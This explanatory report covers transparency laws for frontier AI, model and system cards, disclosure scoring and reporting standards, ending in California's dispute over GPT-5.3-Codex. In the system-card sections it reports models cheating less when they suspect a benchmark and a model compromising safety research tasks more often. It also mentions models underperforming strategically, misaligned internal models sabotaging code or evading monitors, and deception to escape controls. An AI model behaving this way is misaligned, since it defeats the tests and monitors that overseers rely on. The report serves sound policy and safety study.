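# Transparency obligations for frontier AI models: what disclosure can and cannot replace in safety assurance

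## What safety assurance requires and what disclosure duties supply

Transparency obligations for frontier AI legally require developers of the most capable AI models to disclose specified information about those models, their risks and their failures. The European Union's AI Act includes such obligations, which have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. California followed on September 29, 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers hope this information will help outsiders judge whether a model is safe enough to release and use. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much documents written by the developer can help with that judgment.

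### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the largest models behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. Lawmakers chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it can be counted. SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to its top category, general-purpose models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models" for short). A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would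 therefore be presumed a systemic-risk model under the AI Act but would fall below SB 53's threshold.

Safety assurance means giving someone outside the development team justified confidence that a model's risks are acceptable. Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The developer's biologists may be convinced it could not, and they may be right, but the ministry has no assurance until it has good grounds for believing them. Those grounds must be convincing even though the developer profits from a reassuring answer.

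A transparency obligation is a legal duty to give specified information, in a specified form, to the public, a regulator or business customers. For example, a large developer in California must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model.

Evaluation means testing a model, or examining a developer's practices, to learn what they are like. In the pathogen case, testers might give the model a few hundred laboratory troubleshooting problems and compare its answers with those of trained virologists. Verification is narrower and means checking whether one specific claim is true. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a training-compute figure. Whether SB 53 applies to a model depends on that number, so the act directs California's Department of Technology, when it recommends updates to the definitions, to consider whether anyone other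 than the developer could verify who is covered.

An audit is an independent assessment that combines verification and evaluation, using non-public information. The ministry's auditor might rerun the developer's pathogen tests, read the logs to see whether a promised filter on biology questions was running, interview the staff who approved the release, and publish a conclusion but not the logs. Financial auditors work roughly like this. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits could fill a gap, because developers have the access but also a conflict of interest, while outsiders without that conflict usually cannot see enough to judge the risk.

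### Four kinds of disclosure and who receives them

Developers usually publish model documentation as a model card or system card, which describes the model's capabilities, tests, limits and safeguards. California's minimum requirements cover only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. *Article 53* of the EU AI Act goes further, requiring developers to keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and to give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. *Annex XII* lists the information for those businesses, starting with practical matters such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policies and how it interacts with other software.

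A safety framework is a developer's standing statement of how it will assess severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. SB 53 requires large developers to write one, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary instrument that developers can sign to help show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached.

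A risk report applies the framework to one model. The EU version, the Model Report, is the most demanding of the four documents. Commitment 7 of the Code requires it to contain a detailed justification for why the model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all evaluation results that bear on those risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. California requires only summaries.

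Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code warns that the relevant records may be lost, overwritten or scattered by the time a developer learns of an incident, so the developer needs to keep them from the start.

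These documents go to different readers. In the table, a dash means that neither law sets up a separate channel.

| | Public | Regulator | Downstream business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | California: transparency report. EU: summary of training content | EU: full technical documentation, on request | EU: information needed to integrate the model |
| Safety framework | California: the framework, with permitted redactions. EU Code: a summary, where needed to reduce risk | EU Code: unredacted framework | – |
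| Risk report | California: summaries of assessments and results. EU Code: a summary, where needed to reduce risk | EU Code: full Model Report. California: summaries of risks from internal use | – |
| Incident report | California: anonymized yearly overview, from 2027 | California and EU: the report itself | – |

The regulator's column is the fullest because some of the information is commercially valuable or dangerous to publish. Competitors could copy training methods, and a precise account of which attacks got past a model's safeguards would help others get past them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how their models might assist chemical or biological attacks. *Recital 167* of the AI Act cites trade secrets, public and national security, and effective enforcement of the Act as reasons for authorities to keep what they learn confidential. Leaks could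 weaken enforcement because a developer that expects them will probably hand over as little as it can.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar division. Details of current and upcoming training runs would go only to government, while information on risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and other participating developers. The paper concedes that the line is hard to draw, because a new technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

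Confidentiality has limits, though. California lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue that European developers should not be able to certify their own secrets. They cite *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data-protection case in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected blanket claims of trade secrecy and required an authority to weigh each claim. They worry that the public summary of training content may become "formal transparency without functional verifiability", a document that satisfies the rule but that no outsider can check.

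Sending the fuller documents to a regulator also makes the regulator responsible for judging them. The public has to trust that someone in the agency read them, understood them and was free to act. Kolt and colleagues say this requires information security, technical competence, independence, and legal authority with the resources to use it, and that governments still have to build this combination.

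*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses a related term from privacy engineering, "structured transparency", for systems that control who can learn what from sensitive data, when, and for what use. In the disclosure laws, transparency simply means a legal duty to hand over specified information.

### Four questions to put to a disclosure

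In the pathogen example, the developer might publish a system card in which it reports a low score on its biology tests and promises to filter dangerous requests. The health ministry would want to know whether a test was done and reported, whether the result is correct, whether the promised safeguards are in force, and what nobody has looked for.

The easiest question to settle from documents is whether a test was done and reported. A legal duty is more useful here than voluntary publication, because when the law fixes the contents of a report, readers can notice a gap. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. But developers can still choose what to include in a summary, and Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a developer softened or withheld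 negative findings.

An honestly reported result can still be wrong. The usual concern is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers did not use enough prompting, tools, compute or further training to bring out everything the model can do. A low biology score might then reflect inadequate testing more than a safe model. Developers must explain in the Model Report how they elicited the model's capabilities, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, can examine the sample outputs directly. An expert might spot a badly posed question in five transcripts, but she could not tell from them how the model would have scored with better tools and ten times as many attempts. Someone would have to run the test again to find out. Brundage and colleagues add that models become more likely to underperform strategically as they become more capable.

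The ministry also needs to know whether the filter is running today, but a framework or system card records only what a developer intends or claims to do. SB 53 gives large developers a reason to be careful by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, objects that the act contains no systematic way to check, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Developers also change models and the software around them constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that even an auditor's accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

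Disclosure is least able to reveal problems nobody has looked for, since a developer cannot report the result of a test it never thought of. Its staff may share the same blind spots, or may have learned not to voice doubts close to a launch. Outsiders sometimes find what insiders missed. In tests before release, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, identified safety issues that developers then fixed. Incident reports also reveal unexpected failures, but only after they happen and only if they meet the legal definition of an incident. SB 53's definition mostly requires death, injury or other actual harm. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Most near misses would fall outside this definition.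 Kolt and colleagues would have developers report those too.

### Whether disclosure is enough

The thesis to test against the cases is that disclosure enables and helps direct independent evaluation but does not replace it. Kolt and colleagues' scheme shows how the two could work together. After a developer reports a worrying capability, officials consult specialists, ask the developer for more detail, and then request or carry out further evaluations. Officials need the report to know where to use their limited testing capacity, and they need the tests because they would otherwise have only the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues argue more strongly for outside scrutiny. They think transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They expect the problem to grow, partly because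 developers may use some dangerous systems only internally, where outsiders cannot test them.

The rival view is that enforceable disclosure is enough for now. California's legislature considered this option in 2025 with SB 53, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, a broader frontier-model bill. An Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" and said that it relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. Part of the reasoning, according to the act's findings, was that the major developers were already writing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or sufficiently. The legislature therefore made the reporting mandatory and standardized, while trying to spare smaller companies.

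Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They favor disclosure because it produces evidence on which lawmakers can base later rules. Their "trust but verify" approach, which they trace to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), also gives government bodies a role in checking what companies claim, and they write that further policy should follow SB 53.

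Advocates of auditing make some of the better arguments for waiting to require it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits cost money, that the supply of auditors has to grow quickly without losing quality, that auditing could become box-ticking, and that the two highest of their four proposed levels of assurance are not yet feasible. If a legislature made audits compulsory too early, the resulting certificates might reassure people without good reason.

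Much of the disagreement is about what kind of errors developers make. If the serious ones tend to show up in published documents, whistleblower complaints or incident reports, a few years of enforceable disclosure should show where heavier rules are needed. If they are mostly errors that a reader cannot detect, such as a weak test reported accurately, the disclosures will look fine and lawmakers will wait for evidence that does not come. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a bill before Congress that, at least in its title, covers both disclosure and independent evaluation, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (H.R. 9925, July 23, 2026).

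## Model cards and system cards: what a reader can learn from them

The main public evidence about a new frontier model's safety is usually the card its developer publishes with it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document listing a model's intended uses, its limits and its error rates for different groups of people. One of their examples, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, fits on a page. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) still treats that proposal as the conceptual baseline.

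There is far more to test in a frontier model than in a smile detector, because a frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan a cyberattack. Developers also add filters and monitoring that change what users can get out of the model, and a system card covers the model together with those safeguards. According to the online review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from June 2026, has 319 pages. The reviewer, who had already worked through several similar cards, reported skipping parts of it.

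### One card, part by part

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, covers mostly the same topics as the company's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of the November card.

Anthropic's cards open with training and the decision to release. The April 2026 card, for instance, has short sections on training data, crowd workers, external testing and the release process. A reader learns from these sections what the company is willing to state about matters that only it can see, but can rarely check any of it.

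The system card then covers tests for dangerous capabilities under Anthropic's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having the capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons (a level it calls CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2). It reasons that Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from earlier that month, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of CB-2. An outside biologist can see from this that the conclusion would no longer follow if better tools or patient prompting got around those weaknesses. But she probably could not test this herself, because the public version of the model has extra biological safeguards.

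The same part of the card covers the risk that AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic writes that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this view. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as low, and refers the reader to a separate Risk Report from August. Three weeks earlier, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had raised that rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents, rather than its planned alignment tests, had led the company to change its assessment.

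In the cyber section, Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 equals or beats Mythos 5.1 and the older Opus 5 "on all cyber evaluations we report in this system card". This claim covers only the reported evaluations, and a reader cannot tell whether there were others. The company also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards). How reassuring this is depends on who looked, for how long and with what methods.

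The part on everyday safeguards contains some unflattering results, which are fairly believable because Anthropic gains little by inventing them. Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

In the agentic safety tests, the model wrote code or operated a computer on its own. Testers switched off the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production, and Opus 5.5 then refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This is good evidence about the model without those safeguards, but much weaker evidence about the product customers use, which might be a good deal safer. For a simulated covert influence campaign, the company tested a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training,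 so that refusals would not hide what the model could do.

Finally, the cards report on the model's own conduct, including whether it deceives people or cheats at tasks. These results are becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly notice that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures on this from Anthropic's cards. In 36% of audit transcripts for Opus 5.5, and 43% for Mythos 5.2, a tool that inspects the model's internal states found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behavior changed. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the results overstate how well they behave elsewhere.

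Outsiders have begun to measure this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. When one added line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days, but it bears directly on the question cheema raised, which could be answered only by running the model.

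### What another reader found in a card

A careful reader can learn more from a card than its summary suggests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the June 2026 card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers looked only at the documents. They noticed that the card included UK AI Security Institute tests in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. They thought Anthropic had obscured this and other regressions with a reassuring headline. They also objected to a background safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users.

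The reviewers could not check the strongest benchmark results as thoroughly. Several depended on Anthropic's internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that the public interface does not offer, so nobody outside the company could reproduce them. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions during training.

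A long card can also contain plain mistakes. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. Figures in three sections had the wrong model name, and one passage gave the wrong setting for the best result on a business simulation. These errors were small, and Anthropic listed them in a public change log. A reader would find it much harder to spot a mistake in the underlying data.

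### What completeness scores measure

Several research groups have compared developers' disclosures by scoring them against a checklist. The best known is an annual index that rates companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and found a mean of 40.69. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The mean had been 58 a year earlier, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the index changed its criteria in between. The fall therefore partly reflects the new criteria, but some companies also disclose less than they did. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and no longer does.

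According to Wan and colleagues, no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. This matters to anyone reading a card because a model that has already seen a set of harmful requests in training might refuse all of them and still comply with a new one.

Mamirov and colleagues automated the scoring. Their software searched the public web for documentation on 50 models, and three language models then voted on whether each topic was "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". This cost less than $3 in total. Developers lost the most points on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each topic was worth 4 points per model, or 200 across the 50 models, so developers lost 74% of the points available for deception. The numbers warrant some caution because the paper's text counts 23 subsections in the checklist but its table lists 36.

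The same researchers also examined the documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. A reader comparing a dozen models on one point must first find where each developer discusses it.

xAI shares last place in the transparency index, yet Mamirov and colleagues put it among the leading providers, at about 80%. The most likely explanation is that the checklists emphasize different things. Mamirov and colleagues' framework gives 45% of the marks to safety evaluations and critical risks, while many of the index's questions are about data, hardware and economic impact.

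Neither score measures whether the documents are true. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 12% of 400 biology questions correctly with web search, against 60% for experts. All three judges would mark this as detailed. They would give the same mark if a bug in the grading script had thrown out most of the correct answers and the real figure was 52%. Another developer might write only that it had tested biology and found little cause for concern, which could be accurate but would earn fewer points. The judges read only the text, and checking either developer's claim would require access to the model or the test records. A low score is still useful because it shows where outsiders have nothing to examine, but a high score is easier to overrate, especially once developers know the checklist.

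A verdict such as "CB-1 but not CB-2" depends on how the developer's safety framework defines its thresholds, and scores for these frameworks have a similar limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would reach 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

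Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often rely on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Many companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to show that they have broken a commitment. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. A careful company with a vague framework would therefore score lower than a careless company with a precise one.

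### What reporting standards ask for

Reporting standards are meant to make individual test results easier to judge. McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and give examples of good reporting. They argue that current reports often lack the information outsiders need to vouch for a test's quality. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist, and reviewers can use them to grade finished reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025, notes that several developers already share many details with selected bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

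Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, cover evaluations of every kind. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed engineers, evaluators and policy staff. Their framework follows a test from start to finish:

- what the test is meant to measure, and why it is a valid measure
- the scoring rules, baselines and checks for contamination, settled before the test starts
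- logs of the runs and any changes along the way
- who can get the data, and who maintains the test
- what the final report must contain for someone else to repeat the work

They also want every score traced to its exact source. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a well-known mathematics benchmark, refers only to accuracy on the advanced portion of a version called MATH-500, so a reader could mistake it for a score on the whole benchmark.

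Public reporting falls far short of this. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answer or the "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outside party had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outside parties supplied an average of 16.6%. The corpus comes from leaderboards, test software and volunteer contributions, so a setting that a developer disclosed only in a PDF may count as missing. The gaps still matter, because where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

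### Zero successes in 60 trials

A short calculation shows why a reader needs the number of trials. Suppose a card reports that a model failed all 60 attempts to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. Let *p* be its true success rate. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 5%, because a model with a higher rate would succeed at least once in 60 attempts more than 95% of the time. When there are no successes, a rule of thumb for this bound is 3 divided by the number of trials.

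A model with a success rate below 5% may still be able to do the task. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 55% chance of failing all 60 trials (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55), but someone who made 200 attempts with it would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, the testers would need about 300 trials without a success. If the card had said only that the model "did not succeed", a reader could not tell whether the testers had made 60 attempts or only five, which would leave an upper bound of 45%.

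The bound also holds only for the elicitation that the testers used. If they gave the model no tools and one attempt per question, then *p* is the success rate under those conditions. With web search, a better prompt or further training, the rate might be 30%, and the 60 failures would be no evidence against this. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a related caution to its results on model behavior, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

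Readers often cannot find out which elicitation methods a developer used. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared eight developers' reports, each on one model, with the EU Code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their methods. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the entry reads "Not Mentioned". In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI listed custom training, extra software and prompting, but did not specify which methods it used in which evaluations. A reader who saw zero successes in one of those evaluations would have an upper bound on the model's success rate, but would not know which elicitation methods it applied to.

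### The lowest of five runs

Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is correct. Suppose a model's true success rate on a dangerous task is 20%, and the developer makes five separate runs of 20 trials each. On average a run will have four successes. The chance that a given run has two or fewer, which the developer would report as 10% or less, is

0.8^20 + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8^19 + 190 × 0.2^2 × 0.8^18 ≈ 0.21.

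The chance that all five runs are above 10% is therefore (1 − 0.21)^5, or about 0.32. If the developer publishes only the lowest run, there is a 0.68 chance that the reader sees a rate of 10% or less, which is at most half the true rate. If the developer pools all 100 trials, the chance of a result that low is under 1%.

A team can bias its reported results without intending to. It might rerun a test after fixing its software or changing a prompt, then choose the run that seems cleanest. If a high score would delay the launch, the team is more likely to see a low score as clean.

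### Which defects a reporting rule can cure

A missing trial count is the easiest defect to fix, because a rule can require the count, developers can supply it with little effort, and any reader can do the arithmetic.

A rule can also require developers to list every run, which would solve the problem of the lowest run if they comply. But a reader of the card cannot tell whether a run is missing. If developers publicly registered their plans before testing, readers could notice when a registered run was left out. Reuel and colleagues included a field for such a registration and found it empty for all 635 benchmarks in their collection. Without registration, someone has to compare the card with the developer's logs, which does not require running the model.

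Weak elicitation, where testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities, is harder to fix through disclosure. A rule can make the developer describe what it tried, and an expert might see that the effort was thin, for instance because the model had no internet access in a test of research skills. But the model's true success rate would stay unknown until somebody reran the test with more effort. For dangerous capabilities, that person will usually need deeper access than a customer has, because the public version may refuse to answer.

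The developer may also have tested the wrong thing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Declare and Justify* that developers mostly use proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the harm they are worried about. Failure on a proxy is reassuring only if a model that fails it would also fail at the harmful task itself. For example, testers might ask for a complete laboratory protocol in one answer and find that the model cannot write one. An amateur might not need the whole protocol at once. He might get stuck ten times over several weeks and ask for help with one step each time, which the model might handle easily. Listing every trial and setting in the card would not make this test more relevant.

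Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators require developers to state and justify their assumptions that they have considered all the relevant threats, that the proxy is valid and that elicitation was adequate. Outside experts would review the reasons, and development would stop if those were not good enough. The halt is controversial because they also argue that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, especially for models that might act against their developers. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without a halt. A virologist who reads that a developer relied on one-shot protocols would know which test to ask for next, and somebody with access to the model could then run it.

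### Models that developers use internally

Developers normally publish a card when they release a model, but they may have already been using the model internally for months. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do privileged work inside a company, such as doing AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems that train other models. A misaligned model in that position could insert vulnerabilities into code or corrupt its successors' training data. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the developer's assessments of such risks, and the EU Code requires a description of how a model has been used in development, but neither specifies what developers should disclose about those deployments.

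Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Some are quite specific, such as whether internal models typically work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to get the model to fool its own monitors. They suggest reporting benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

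Developers have reasons to resist such disclosure beyond the usual worries about trade secrets and attackers. News that a company had shifted much of its computing to internal research might push its rivals to do the same, and a misaligned model could use a detailed account of its monitoring to evade it. Charnock and colleagues would address most of these concerns by having developers publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted third parties, but admit that a developer's reputation could still suffer if a regulator dislikes what it reads.

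Their list would fill a real gap, but the answers would be harder to check for a model with no public version than for a public one. Only the developer can count how many changes a human reviewed. Outsiders with ordinary access to Fable 5.2 could discover within days that it cheats less when it thinks it is in a benchmark. If the model had no public version, they would have to ask the company for access.

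## California's disclosure law and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and legally requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of failing to follow its framework. Nearly all the evidence on both sides came from documents OpenAI had published. Ten months later, no court or state agency has publicly ruled on the accusation.

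### What SB 53 requires

Every developer above the act's compute threshold must publish a basic transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only those also above the revenue threshold need a framework and risk summaries.

The statute, which AGORA reproduces, defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

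A framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, but the act does not set danger thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to third parties, and a system card with the right contents counts. Each large developer explains in its own framework how much a model must change before it needs a new report, which leaves room for argument. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher for the Midas Project, describes a case from February, when Google upgraded the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas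 Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that it had run additional ones. A week after the upgrade, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think users had been using the new model all along, but although outsiders could see the jump in the score, only Google knew which model was running.

A large developer's report must cover the involvement of third-party evaluators, but the developer could lawfully report that there was none. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. Legislators removed that clause before the final vote. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. California enacted separate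 laws on AI auditors in 2026.

Developers send incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and both are exempt from public-records requests. The summaries are due quarterly unless the developer informs the office of another reasonable schedule. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review what developers send, but the act gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model.

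An employee may therefore be the only person able to contradict a company's report. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable manager. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who found the same problem would have to use California's older, general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this narrow eligibility to late amendments.

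Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement or failing to follow its own framework. The good-faith exception for false statements does not cover failing to follow the framework, so a company that sincerely misread its framework could still be liable.

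New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that it would be amended to bring it closer to SB 53, and the amendments removed the bar on release. From January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers and publish annual reports, whereas California has no dedicated supervisor and relies on its emergency agency to receive incident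 reports.

### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

The disputed rule is in a table that lists safeguards in one column and explains the risk in the next. For a model at this level, OpenAI lists safeguards "against misalignment" as a requirement "for large-scale internal deployment". These protect against the model itself, for example if it deceives its developers or sabotages their research. OpenAI states no further condition in the safeguards column. In the risk column, it describes a model that could get around sandboxes or monitoring "in conjunction with"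 long-range autonomy, which it defines as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

The first table suggests that a High model needs the safeguards even if it lacks long-range autonomy, because it lists them among the requirements for High models without that condition. OpenAI's narrower reading is also plausible, since a safeguard normally addresses the risk described next to it. A second table can be read either way. Its entry for long-range autonomy requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. A critic could take that to include every High model. OpenAI could reply that an entry about long-range autonomy concerns only models that have it.

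The narrower reading also makes less difference than it seems to, because a model that can automate a whole cyberattack against a defended target must already have something close to long-range autonomy. The extra condition would mainly exempt models that qualify as High for their skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

### How OpenAI rated the model

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. CEO Sam Altman described it on X as "our first model that hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is more cautious, stating that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

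The evidence was fairly strong. The model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber evaluations. In one of them, a set of simulated network attacks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate set run by the security firm Irregular.

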